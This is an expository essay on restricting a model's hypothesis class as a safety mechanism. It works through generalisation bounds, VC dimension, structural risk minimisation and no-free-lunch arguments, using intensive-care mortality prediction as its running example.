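# Structural priors as a safety mechanism: restricting what a learned system can represent

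## Hypothesis classes, structural priors and two meanings of risk

A machine-learning system learns by choosing one function from a set that its designers fixed before training, called the hypothesis class. Designers can shrink this set by building an assumption about the right function into the model's architecture, such as that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after the cat moves to the left, or that a simulated collision conserves energy. Such an assumption, called a structural prior, comes from what the designers believe rather than from the data. Structural priors have long helped systems learn from fewer examples. They are also a candidate safety mechanism, because a system cannot compute a function that its architecture cannot represent.

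### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. For example, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, trained several models to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. They used a public set of 21,139 intensive-care records, 13.2% of them for patients who died. The inputs are 48 hours of readings for 17 clinical measurements, including blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate, and the label is whether the patient died in hospital. Each model is a function h that turns the inputs into an estimated probability of death.

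A loss function scores each estimate against what happened. Under squared loss, an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01 if the patient survives and 0.81 if the patient dies. The average loss over the training records is the training error. A hospital cares about the next patient, so the relevant quantity is the statistical risk, R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], which is the expected loss L when a patient with measurements X and outcome Y comes from a given distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly because the distribution is unknown. The difference between statistical risk and training error is the generalisation gap, and much of learning theory is about when that gap is small. The standard results assume that old and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

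### Why learning needs a bias

Data alone cannot determine how to label inputs they don't cover. Poole and Mackworth show this by counting possible functions, in a textbook section titled *7.6 Limitations*. If each patient is described by m yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^m possible kinds of patient and 2^(2^m) functions that predict death or survival for each kind. Ten inputs give 1,024 kinds. Suppose the records cover 600 of these, with no contradictions. Then 2^424 functions fit the records perfectly, and for any kind of patient missing from the records, half of those functions predict death and half predict survival. If every function were equally likely to be correct, no method could beat a coin toss on a new kind of patient. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

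Hospitals do make useful predictions, so at least one premise of the no-free-lunch argument must be wrong. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) reject the assumption that all functions are equally likely. They argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks already favour it. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object to the view that a learning algorithm uses only data. They argue that a standard algorithm also takes a hypothesis class as input, and that we can reasonably ask it only to do as well as possible relative to that class. The two replies are compatible, and neither removes the need for a bias. The second raises a problem for safety, because a guarantee relative to the class can hold in full even when every function in the class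 is bad.

### Hard restrictions and soft preferences

A bias can remove functions or merely disfavour them. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medical statistics, removes some. It multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Whatever the weights, a rise in body temperature either always raises the estimated risk or always lowers it. This hard restriction is wrong here, since both hypothermia and high fever are dangerous and the true curve is U-shaped. Pias and colleagues found that for every vital sign they varied on its own, their logistic model could detect at most one of the two dangerous extremes. Statisticians call it misspecification when the right function lies outside the class.

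A soft preference keeps the U-shaped curves in the class but penalises their use. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of a polynomial model that may include high powers of the input, with a training objective that penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. Training then selects a straight line when the data lie on one, because it fits and incurs the smallest penalty, and uses the higher powers when the data bend. Wilson thinks this is generally the better design and calls hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable. If that is right, it would undercut much of the case for using restrictions to improve accuracy. It would not settle whether to use them for safety, where the aim may be to ensure that some function is never selected, however strongly the data favour it.

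### Two meanings of risk

Statistical risk need not measure harm. About 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals die there, according to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*. Out of 10,000 patients, a model that predicts survival for everyone would therefore miss about 200 deaths and make no other errors. A second model that flags 150 of those 200 patients but raises 400 false alarms would make 450 errors. If every error counts as 1, its statistical risk is more than double the first model's. But if a missed death does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, the second model has the lower expected harm.

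Safety risk is the expected severity of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A designer can bring the two meanings of risk closer by including harm to people in the loss function. But Varshney (2016) points out in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that ordinary loss functions depend only on the prediction and the outcome, while the harm a mistake does may also depend on whom it concerns.

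Even a perfect loss function would not cover every aspect of safety. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), by the IBM researcher Varshney and the engineer Homa Alemzadeh, defines safety as the reduction of both expected harm and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. The paper develops a definition that Varshney had adapted from the engineering literature. Risk in this sense can be calculated as an expectation because the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, because of a lack of knowledge that somebody could in principle obtain. For example, the training records may come from a different population than future patients, and they may contain no patients of some rare kind. In a small ward, a handful of patients can also fare much worse than the long-run average, even with the best possible model.

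Some decision theorists deny the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, an objection that Varshney and Alemzadeh mention and set aside. In *Safe Design* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a practical reason for keeping the distinction. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson's engineer installs them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. A bound on statistical risk may also be wrong if its assumptions are false.

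These concerns matter more in some applications than in others. Varshney distinguishes uses such as diagnosis, lending and sentencing, where mistakes are serious and data is often scarce, from uses such as choosing the compression level of a video stream, where minimising statistical risk is enough.

### Excluding the hazard

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 engineering methods for making things safer into four groups, which Varshney and Alemzadeh apply to machine learning. Safety reserves are spare strength, as in a bridge that can bear twice its expected load. Designers of a learning system can build in a similar reserve by choosing the model that performs best under the worst plausible conditions. Safe fail means that a breakdown does no damage. For example, a mortality model can fail safely by giving no estimate and referring the case to a doctor.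 Procedural safeguards, such as audits and staff training, work from outside the system.

The remaining group is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, the builders of a hydrogen airship could add equipment to keep the gas from igniting, or they could remove the hazard by using a gas that does not burn. Hansson describes a preference across engineering for removing the hazard, so fireproof materials are better than flammable ones that somebody has to keep cool.

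Changing the hypothesis class of a learned model is the counterpart of changing the gas. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose to admit only models that people can read, and only inputs causally related to the outcome. They claim this requires regularisation or constraints beyond those of structural risk minimisation, the textbook method of trading fit against the complexity of the class. They expect to lose some measured accuracy and accept that in return for less uncertainty.

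An IBM project to predict which employees would resign shows why ordinary complexity control might not be enough. Some of the most useful inputs reflected contracts that tied staff to the company for a fixed period after IBM had bought their employer. The pattern was real in the records but would not last. A penalty on complexity gives no reason to drop such a pattern, since it can be simple and fit the data well. The team found the pattern by reading the model's rules. The case is a plausible illustration, not a measurement of harm avoided, and the claim covers soft preferences ("regularisation") as well as hard restrictions. It still suggests that making a class smaller helps only if the restriction excludes the source of the harm, as replacing an airship's hydrogen removes the gas that burns.

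### From a smaller class to a safer system

A more general argument, from learning theory, does not depend on knowing what the hazard is. It starts from generalisation bounds, which are theorems showing that, with high probability, statistical risk is at most the training error plus a complexity term. The argument needs five premises to get from these bounds to a conclusion about safety.

1. A smaller hypothesis class has a smaller complexity term.
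2. A smaller complexity term means a smaller generalisation gap.
3. Training error stays low under the restriction.
4. The conditions of use resemble the training data.
5. Low statistical risk means low safety risk.

The link between the class and the complexity term is the most secure of these. In the classical theory, the term depends on capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any possible sample. In an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, straight-line boundaries between two groups have less capacity than quadratic ones, and the class of all polynomial boundaries has infinite capacity. Removing functions from a class can never increase its capacity, but may leave it unchanged if the remaining functions are just as flexible.

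The theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap, so reducing the complexity term lowers the bound but does not necessarily shrink the gap. Modern neural networks have hypothesis classes so large that the classical bound is vacuous, yet many of them predict new data well. Lowering the bound for such a network may change what one can prove about it without changing how it behaves.

A useless model can also have a small gap. For example, a class might contain only one function, which gives every patient a 13.2% chance of dying. That function cannot overfit, and it will perform about as well on new patients as on the records, but it cannot tell a dying patient from a healthy one. Low training error depends on the structural prior being true, or close to true, and the theory of the gap does not address whether it is.

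Pias and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions of use change. They took records of patients with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into dangerous ranges, which gave most of their 177,507 artificial cases. By one measure of distance between datasets, the cases with several altered signs lay 33.4 from the training data, against 12.4 for an ordinary test set. The models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. Two methods that combine many decision trees did well on the ordinary test set but hardly reacted to the altered signs. The cases are extreme by design and doctors reviewed only 18 of them directly, so the 66% does not estimate how many patients the models would miss on a real ward. The study does show that models can do well on an ordinary test set and still miss many dangerous cases.

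The last premise can fail even when predictions stay good in use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that used to give all its patients palliative radiotherapy and now reserves it for those with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiation. These patients now die sooner, and the model separates short from long survivors even better than before. The example measures how well the model ranks patients rather than its average loss, so it is not a direct counterexample to the premise. But average loss has the same problem, because a score that compares predictions with outcomes cannot show whether the prediction helped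 to cause the outcome.

If any of the five premises fails, the system may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows it.

Restricting the class can also improve safety without relying on the bound, by making a particular failure impossible. Doctors grade consciousness after a brain injury on the Glasgow Coma Scale, where 15 is normal and 3 is the worst score. One of the neural networks that Pias and colleagues tested gave a patient with a score of 7 a much higher chance of survival than a patient with a score of 9, although the first patient was no better on any part of the scale and worse on two. If the class contains only functions in which a worse score never lowers the estimated risk of death, no training run can produce that mistake. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the training data, including its size, or about whether future patients will resemble past ones.

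A structural prior works as a safety mechanism only if it excludes the dangerous behaviour and the remaining functions are good enough to use. On the coma scores, the logistic model in the same study gave consistent and sensible estimates, and clearly beat the neural networks. But when the researchers pushed six vital signs into their dangerously high ranges at once, the model lowered its estimate of the risk in every case. Its form guarantees that estimated risk moves in one direction as a reading rises, but it learns which direction from the data, and for temperature it learned that risk falls. A designer could set the direction by hand. That would rule the error out for the coma scale, but for temperature neither direction is right.

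## How a smaller class tightens the generalisation bound

A smaller hypothesis class lowers the complexity term in a generalisation bound. For a finite class, the proof takes only a few lines and shows how drastic a restriction has to be before the bound improves noticeably.

### The bound for one function

Suppose that a hospital writes down a single rule for predicting deaths before anyone looks at the records, and then tries it on n patients. Each wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and each correct one as 0. The rule's error on these patients, R̂(h), is the share of wrong predictions. Its statistical risk, R(h), is the chance that it will be wrong about the next patient. Estimating R(h) from R̂(h) is like estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often the sample misleads. For independent losses between 0 and 1,

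P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The hospital chooses an acceptable probability of failure δ, sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk exceeds the observed error by less than √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.012. A rule that was wrong about 10% of the patients therefore has a risk of at most 11.2%, unless the sample was among the 5% for which the bound can fail.

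### The bound for a finite class

A learning algorithm picks its function after seeing the data, so the calculation no longer holds. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

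A function can fit its training data by luck in the same way. A function that does no better than a coin toss has a 1 in 2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of being right about 20 patients in a row. Among 2^20 such functions with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets all 20 right is about 63%. An algorithm that minimises training error will then select a function that does no better than a coin toss on new patients.

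The solution is to make Hoeffding's inequality hold for every function in the class at once. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If the class H contains |H| functions, the chance that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(1/δ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in the class satisfies

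R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The guarantee holds however the algorithm chooses its function, because it covers every function in H. Covering them all introduces ln|H| into the bound. The table gives the complexity term for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, along with a sharper bound that applies when the chosen function makes no training errors.

| Hypothesis class | Complexity term | Bound on risk if training error is zero |
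|---|---|---|
| One function | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 2^20 functions | 0.029 | 0.0017 |
| 2^1000 functions | 0.187 | 0.070 |
| One million free 32-bit parameters | 33 | 2,218 |

With high probability, a model's error rate on new data exceeds its training error rate by at most about √(ln N / 2m), where N is the number of models in the class and m is the number of training examples. A million 32-bit parameters can take 2^32,000,000 combinations of values, so with 10,000 examples this term is about 33. The bound is then vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion examples. With 10,000 examples, the term falls below 1 once the model has about 900 free parameters or fewer.

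The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so modest restrictions barely tighten it. Halving a class of 2^20 functions lowers the term by 0.0006. To halve the term for a class of 2^1000 functions, designers would have to cut the class to about 2^250, keeping one function in every 2^750. Structural priors can make cuts on this scale. With ten yes-or-no inputs, each recording whether some reading is abnormal, there are 2^1024 possible functions and the term is 0.189. If the designers assume that only the number of abnormal readings matters, there are eleven possible counts, so the class shrinks to 2^11 functions and the term falls to 0.023.

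A restriction can remove a hazard without noticeably improving the bound. For example, removing one dangerous function from a class of 2^20 lowers the term by less than a billionth, even though it might be the most useful change anyone could make to the system.

The sharper bound in the table has a simpler proof. A function with risk above ε makes no mistakes on n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). The union bound then gives R(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n for any h with no training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this when the class contains the right function, which guarantees that an error-free choice exists. A true structural prior shrinks the class and keeps that function, but a false one may remove it, leaving some training error and only the weaker square-root bound.

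Course notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) use the same method to compare the chosen function with the best one in the class. If the algorithm minimises training error, the risk of its choice exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most √(2 ln((|H| + 1)/δ) / n). For 2^20 functions and 10,000 examples this is 0.058, twice the term in the table, because the chosen function's training error can be lower than its risk while the best function's is higher. The bound does not show how low the best function's risk is.

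### Infinite classes and VC dimension

If a model's weights can take any real value, the class is infinite and so is ln|H|. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the distinct ways the class can label the sample, instead of counting its functions. Two functions that make the same predictions for every patient in the sample have the same training error, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

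Seldin illustrates this with straight lines through the origin of a plane, where each line labels one side positive and the other negative. These lines can label two suitably placed points in all four possible ways, but three points in at most six of the eight possible ways. As the sample grows, the number of labellings the lines can produce rises polynomially, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point.

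A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of that set. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Lines in the plane can shatter the three corners of a triangle, but they can't shatter any set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from them. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. Their VC dimension is therefore 3. In d dimensions, linear classifiers have a VC dimension of d + 1.

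A class's VC dimension can equal its number of parameters, but the two can also differ. Zhao gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of sin(ax). It has one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a large enough a makes the wave oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably placed points. This requires unlimited precision in a. On a computer that stores a in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^32 functions, and the bound for finite classes gives a term of 0.035 with 10,000 examples.

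To get a bound from the VC dimension, the proof replaces the unknown risk with the error on an imaginary second sample of n patients. If a function's risk is far above its training error, its error on the second sample will probably be well above its training error too. A class with VC dimension k can label the 2n patients in at most (2n)^k + 1 ways. For any one labelling, a random split of the patients into two halves is unlikely to put many more of the errors into one half than into the other. A union bound over the labellings then gives, in Seldin's version,

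R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8/n) · ln(2((2n)^k + 1)/δ)).

A logistic model can take one reading for each of 17 clinical measurements and raise an alarm when the estimated risk of death is high enough. Its boundary is linear, so its VC dimension is 18, and with 10,000 patients the complexity term is 0.38. Adding the square of each reading would let the model treat both very low and very high temperatures as dangerous, but it would also raise the VC dimension to as much as 35 and the complexity term to 0.53. Adding the products of all pairs of readings as well would raise them to 171 and 1.17, making the bound vacuous.

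Restricting the model to linear boundaries tightens the bound, but not enough to be of much use here. In the intensive-care records that Pias and colleagues used, a rule that predicts survival for everyone is wrong 13.2% of the time. With a term of 0.38, the bound cannot show that the linear model does better than this rule. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses a slightly tighter version of the formula in its simulations and calls it intentionally conservative in small samples. With two inputs and 100 examples, that version gives a term of 1.26.

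The bound is even weaker for neural networks. Zhao shows that for networks whose units output only a sign, the VC dimension grows at most in proportion to p log p, where p is the number of parameters. The resulting bound is informative only when there are at least roughly as many examples as parameters.

### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of points. A class may be much less flexible on real patient data. For example, blood pressure readings taken at the same moment tend to rise and fall together, so some combinations rarely occur. Rademacher complexity accounts for this by measuring how well the class can fit random signs on typical data.

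To compute it, draw n patients and toss a coin for each to get a sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1. Then search the class for the function whose errors line up best with the signs, such as one that is wrong about every patient with a +1 and right about every patient with a −1. The complexity is the average result over many draws of patients and signs:

ℜₙ(H) = E[ sup over h in H of |(1/n) Σ σᵢ L(h(Xᵢ), Yᵢ)| ].

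Here "sup" stands for the best alignment that any function in the class can reach or approach. Because the signs carry no information, the alignment measures only the flexibility of the class. It is close to 0 for a single function and about 1/2 for a class that can produce every labelling. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between risk and training error is at most 2ℜₙ(H) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) for every function in the class. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.014, so the bound depends almost entirely on 2ℜₙ(H). That term reaches 1 when the class can fit any signs, which makes the bound vacuous.

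A restriction lowers a class's Rademacher complexity only if it removes the functions that fit random signs best. For large neural networks, measuring this complexity on real data does little to tighten the bound. Zhao cites experiments in which deep networks trained on real inputs with randomly assigned labels learned those labels almost perfectly. A class that can do this has near-maximal complexity. Tighter bounds for such networks use information beyond the architecture, such as the size of the learned weights or a prior distribution over functions.

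### Structural risk minimisation

So far the designers have had to choose one class before seeing the data. Structural risk minimisation, a method Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out in a 1974 book, lets them use the data to help make this choice. The designers arrange several classes in a nested sequence, each containing the one before, and divide the failure probability δ among them. Class i might get δ/(i(i + 1)), since these shares add up to at most δ. The designers then select the function and class with the lowest sum of training error and complexity term. The guarantee still applies to the selected function because it holds for all the classes at once.

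The three models with 17 measurements form such a sequence. The table shows their penalties for 100,000 patients, together with invented training errors.

| Boundary | Penalty | Training error (invented) | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.134 | 0.12 | 0.254 |
| Linear plus squares | 0.186 | 0.06 | 0.246 |
| All quadratics | 0.409 | 0.05 | 0.459 |

The method selects the middle class because its better fit outweighs its larger penalty. Suppose the designers add a class at the start of the sequence, containing only the rule that everyone survives. Its training error is 13.2%, and its penalty is below 0.01 because it contains only one rule. Its bound of about 0.14 is lower than the other three, so the method would give the hospital a model that never raises an alarm. With a million patients and the same training errors, the original middle class would narrowly have the lowest bound,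 at 0.124. The loss function again counts a missed death the same as a false alarm.

Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, contrast structural risk minimisation with restricting the class before learning starts. Structural risk minimisation adds a complexity penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises, which discourages the more complex nested classes but does not exclude them. The algorithm can still select a dangerous function if enough data support it.

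### Why some limit on the class is necessary

A better proof could improve the constants in these bounds but could not remove their dependence on the class. Seldin shows this with a group of 2n students, each with an identity number. The task is to predict from the number whether a student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and the class contains all 2^(2n) ways of assigning even or odd to the students. An algorithm sees n students, drawn at random with possible repeats, and finds a function that fits them perfectly. At least half the students are missing from the sample, and for those it can only guess. Its expected risk is therefore at least 0.25 however many students there are, and about 0.30 for a large group.

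The same construction works for any class with infinite VC dimension. Such a class can shatter arbitrarily large sets of points, so for every sample size it can produce every labelling of some set twice as large. Seldin proves that the expected largest gap in the class is then at least 0.25 for some distribution and choice of labels. More data does not lower this bound, because the class also shatters a set twice the size of the larger sample.

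Zhao states that, for yes-or-no classification, a learner can reach any desired accuracy with a sample size that works for every distribution if and only if the class has finite VC dimension. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution therefore requires some limit on the class. A learner with an unlimited class may still succeed on actual patients, because their outcomes depend on their condition, whereas birthdays do not depend on identity numbers.

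### When a tighter bound does not mean less error

The error may be far below the bound. In the birthday example, the finite-class formula gives a term of at least 0.83, but the actual gap is about 0.30. Buchholz and Raidl point out that the VC dimension is a property of a class, not of any single function in it. Suppose one team trains a linear model, another allows all quadratics, and both end up with the same linear boundary. The two models will treat every future patient identically. Yet with 10,000 patients, the first team's complexity term is 0.38, while the second's is 1.17, which is vacuous.

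A restriction reduces the actual error only if it leads the algorithm to select a better function. This often happens when data is scarce, because a smaller class contains fewer functions that fit the data by luck. But whether it happens depends on the class, the data and the algorithm together, so the bound alone cannot establish it.

A hospital can certify a finished model much more easily by testing it on 10,000 patients whose records were not used in training. For those patients the model is a single fixed function, so the term is 0.012 even if the model has a million parameters. Comparing 20 finished models on the same patients and keeping the best raises the term only to 0.017. A test set is therefore usually a better way to get a low, trustworthy figure for statistical risk than a smaller class. However, it uses up data, and its results don't show why training produced a good model.

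The bounds also require designers to fix the class before they see the data. Suppose a team looks at 10,000 of 20,000 students, writes down a table of their birthdays with guesses for everyone else, and then declares this table the only member of its class. The single-function formula would put the risk at no more than 0.012, but the true risk is about 0.25, because the table is right about the half the team looked at and wrong about roughly half of the rest. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* likewise warns against using Hoeffding's formula for a classifier on the sample that trained it. In a less blatant, more realistic case, a team might try several architectures, keep the one that fits best and report the bound for that architecture alone. A valid bound has to cover everything the team would have been willing to select, as structural risk minimisation does by dividing δ in advance.

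A smaller class also does not restore the guarantee when the data break the assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter. Independence can fail even within one hospital. If 10,000 records come from 1,000 patients, and each patient's ten records are nearly identical, the sample provides little more information than 1,000 independent examples. For a class of 2^20 functions, the term should then be about 0.092 instead of 0.029.

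The bound is looser when some errors are far more harmful than others. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a maximum loss, and the complexity term grows in proportion to that maximum. If a missed death counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the term for a class of 2^20 functions rises from 0.029 to 2.9, on a scale where a false alarm has a loss of 1. Showing that a failure is rare also takes a very large sample. Suppose a hospital wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model makes a catastrophic error for at most one patient in a million. For a class of 2^20 functions, the zero-error bound requires about 17 million examples without such an error. Shrinking the class to a single function reduces this to 3 million, the minimum for this bound. If the structural prior makes the catastrophic error impossible, the hospital needs no examples to rule it out.

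## What restriction costs in expressiveness

A restriction that tightens the bound can also remove the best functions from the class. If no good function remains, the error stays high however much data the hospital collects. Whether a restriction helps depends on how much data there is and how close its assumption is to the truth.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Some error is unavoidable. If 30% of patients with identical readings die, even the best possible rule will be wrong about 30% of them. Let R* be the lowest statistical risk that any function could reach, R_H the lowest risk in the class H, and R(ĥ) the risk of the function that the algorithm selects. Then the excess error of the selected function splits into two parts:

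R(ĥ) − R* = (R_H − R*) + (R(ĥ) − R_H).

The approximation error, R_H − R*, depends only on the class and the distribution. The estimation error, R(ĥ) − R_H, arises because the algorithm has to choose a function using a finite sample. Removing functions from the class can never lower the approximation error, but it usually lowers the estimation error because fewer functions can appear best on the sample by chance. At the extreme, the class whose only function gives every patient a 13.2% chance of dying has no estimation error, so all of its excess error is approximation error.

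This split resembles the better-known one between bias and variance, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) warns that the two splits differ. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction of models trained on many different samples, so it depends on the algorithm as well as the class. An algorithm that heavily penalises steep curves can be badly biased even if the right curve is in its class.

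The bounds limit only the estimation error. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) calls this an asymmetry in the theory, because designers have to use their knowledge of the problem to judge, less formally, whether a class contains good functions.

### How the balance shifts as data grow

Suppose a hospital can choose between two classes of functions. Class A has 2^20 functions, and the best one is wrong for 8% of patients. Class B has 2^1000 functions, and the best one is wrong for 2%. For simplicity, assume each class's training error equals the error of its best function, and add the complexity term from the finite-class formula with δ = 0.05.

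With 10,000 examples, the guarantee is about 10.9% for class A and 20.7% for class B. Class B fits six points better, but its complexity term is almost sixteen points larger. With a million examples, both complexity terms shrink to a tenth, and the guarantees are about 8.3% for class A and 3.9% for class B. The two guarantees are equal, at about 9.1%, near 69,000 examples.

These figures are guarantees, and the models' actual errors may cross much earlier. A hospital that can afford to train both models could check this by testing them on new patients.

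Goldblum and colleagues describe a similar reversal between two image classifiers in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, beats the larger and more flexible ViT-B/16 on the CIFAR datasets, which have 50,000 training images each. ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, which has more than a million. The datasets also differ in their images and categories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. A weighted combination of the two networks, with a penalty on using the larger one, did well on both, which supports using a soft preference for the smaller network rather than a fixed choice between them.

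### True, approximately true and false restrictions

A restriction is true if the restricted class still contains a function with the lowest possible risk. It is approximately true if the best remaining function is nearly as good, and false if that function is clearly worse. The table shows how much this matters for class A, assuming 2% is the lowest error any function could reach.

| Class | Best error in the class | Guarantee, 10,000 examples | Guarantee, 1,000,000 examples | Class B has the better guarantee above |
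|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, restriction true | 2% | 4.9% | 2.3% | Never |
| A, approximately true | 3% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 2.5 million examples |
| A, false | 8% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 69,000 examples |
| B | 2% | 20.7% | 3.9% | – |

A fixed restriction helps less as data grow. If it is exactly true, its advantage shrinks towards zero but never becomes a handicap. If it is not exactly true, the larger model class eventually performs better, at a sample size inversely proportional to the square of the error the restriction adds. If the restriction adds only a tenth of a point of error, this takes about 250 million examples, more than most hospitals will ever have. Many useful restrictions are only approximately true. For example, treating rotated images as the same digit works for a handwritten 6 that is slightly tilted, but not for one that is upside down.

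Designers who chose class A to exclude a hazard might keep it even after the crossover. With a million examples and a false restriction, their guaranteed error would be 4.4 points higher. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the excluded failure is compared with the extra ordinary mistakes.

### When the right function is missing

If a class of limited capacity excludes the true function, a learner that minimises training error over that class approaches the function in it with the lowest expected error as the training data grows. That function can be badly wrong about some patients. Suppose a model estimates the risk of death from temperature alone, and its estimate must either never fall or never rise as temperature increases. The shares and risks in this table are invented.

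| Temperature | Share of patients | True risk of death | Best estimate in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 30% | 11.2% |
| Normal | 80% | 10% | 11.2% |
| High | 15% | 30% | 30% |

A risk function that never falls as temperature rises cannot give cold patients a higher risk than normal ones. Under squared loss, its best fit gives both groups their combined average, 11.2%. A function that never rises would have to merge the normal and high groups instead, which increases the loss more because high temperatures are three times as common as low ones. More data only brings the estimate closer to 11.2%. A million records would include about 50,000 cold patients, of whom about 15,000 died, and the model would still put their risk at 11.2%.

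A restriction that is badly false for a small group can still be approximately true on average. Here, the approximation error is 0.0019 and the unavoidable squared loss is 0.114, so the model's risk is less than 2% above the best possible.

The function that a misspecified learner approaches also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where the table's shares of low and high temperatures were swapped, making low temperatures three times as common as high ones, the best function in the class would predict 30% for cold patients and 11.2% for feverish ones. The true curve would be the same in both hospitals, so a learner whose class contained it would approach the same function in both.

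Designers can sometimes fix an error by changing the function class when more data would not help. If they replace temperature with its distance from normal, a function that never decreases can represent all three risks correctly. The new class is no larger than the old one, but it correctly assumes that risk never decreases as temperature moves further from normal.

A team first has to notice the problem. In a class with a small complexity term, training error is usually close to statistical risk, so a class with no good functions will usually have high training error. Sterkenburg counts this as a separate benefit of a simple class, which holds even when the class is bad. But high training error could come from misspecification or unavoidable noise. The 8% error in class A might look like noise until someone shows that class B reaches 2% on new patients. The error on cold patients barely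 affects the average, so the team would have to check that group separately.

Estimates of the model's uncertainty may miss the problem too. One common method is to train many models on different samples and measure how much they disagree. With enough data, every model in the temperature example would put the risk for cold patients near 11.2%, so the measured uncertainty would be close to zero. *Position* (2025) argues that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty leave out approximation error, and that bias can make the data look noisier than they are. A false restriction can therefore lower the measured uncertainty without adding any knowledge.

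### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

The coin-toss argument about unseen kinds of patient is a simple form of a theorem that the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Averaged uniformly over all possible learning problems, every algorithm has an expected error of one half on yes-or-no questions about inputs it has not seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. If a rule predicts each morning's oatmeal from the mornings before, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history, because the rule's prediction each morning determines which outcome would make it right. So every such rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. The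 average error rate is one half, even for a rule that always predicts the opposite of the day before.

Averaging uniformly means assuming that past mornings reveal nothing about the next one. Wolpert replied that anyone who assumes a more favourable distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution, and they see no good reason to accept that assumption. They do accept a weaker version of the theorem that needs no average. For any algorithm that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a problem on which its expected risk is at least a quarter, even though another algorithm would solve that problem perfectly.

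The weaker version of the No Free Lunch theorem implies that every restriction that makes learning possible fails on some problems, but it does not favour small or large hypothesis classes. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. One vector describes the algorithm, and the other gives the probability of each target. A structural prior helps to the extent that it matches the algorithm to the probable targets, but we cannot learn from this formula which targets those are.

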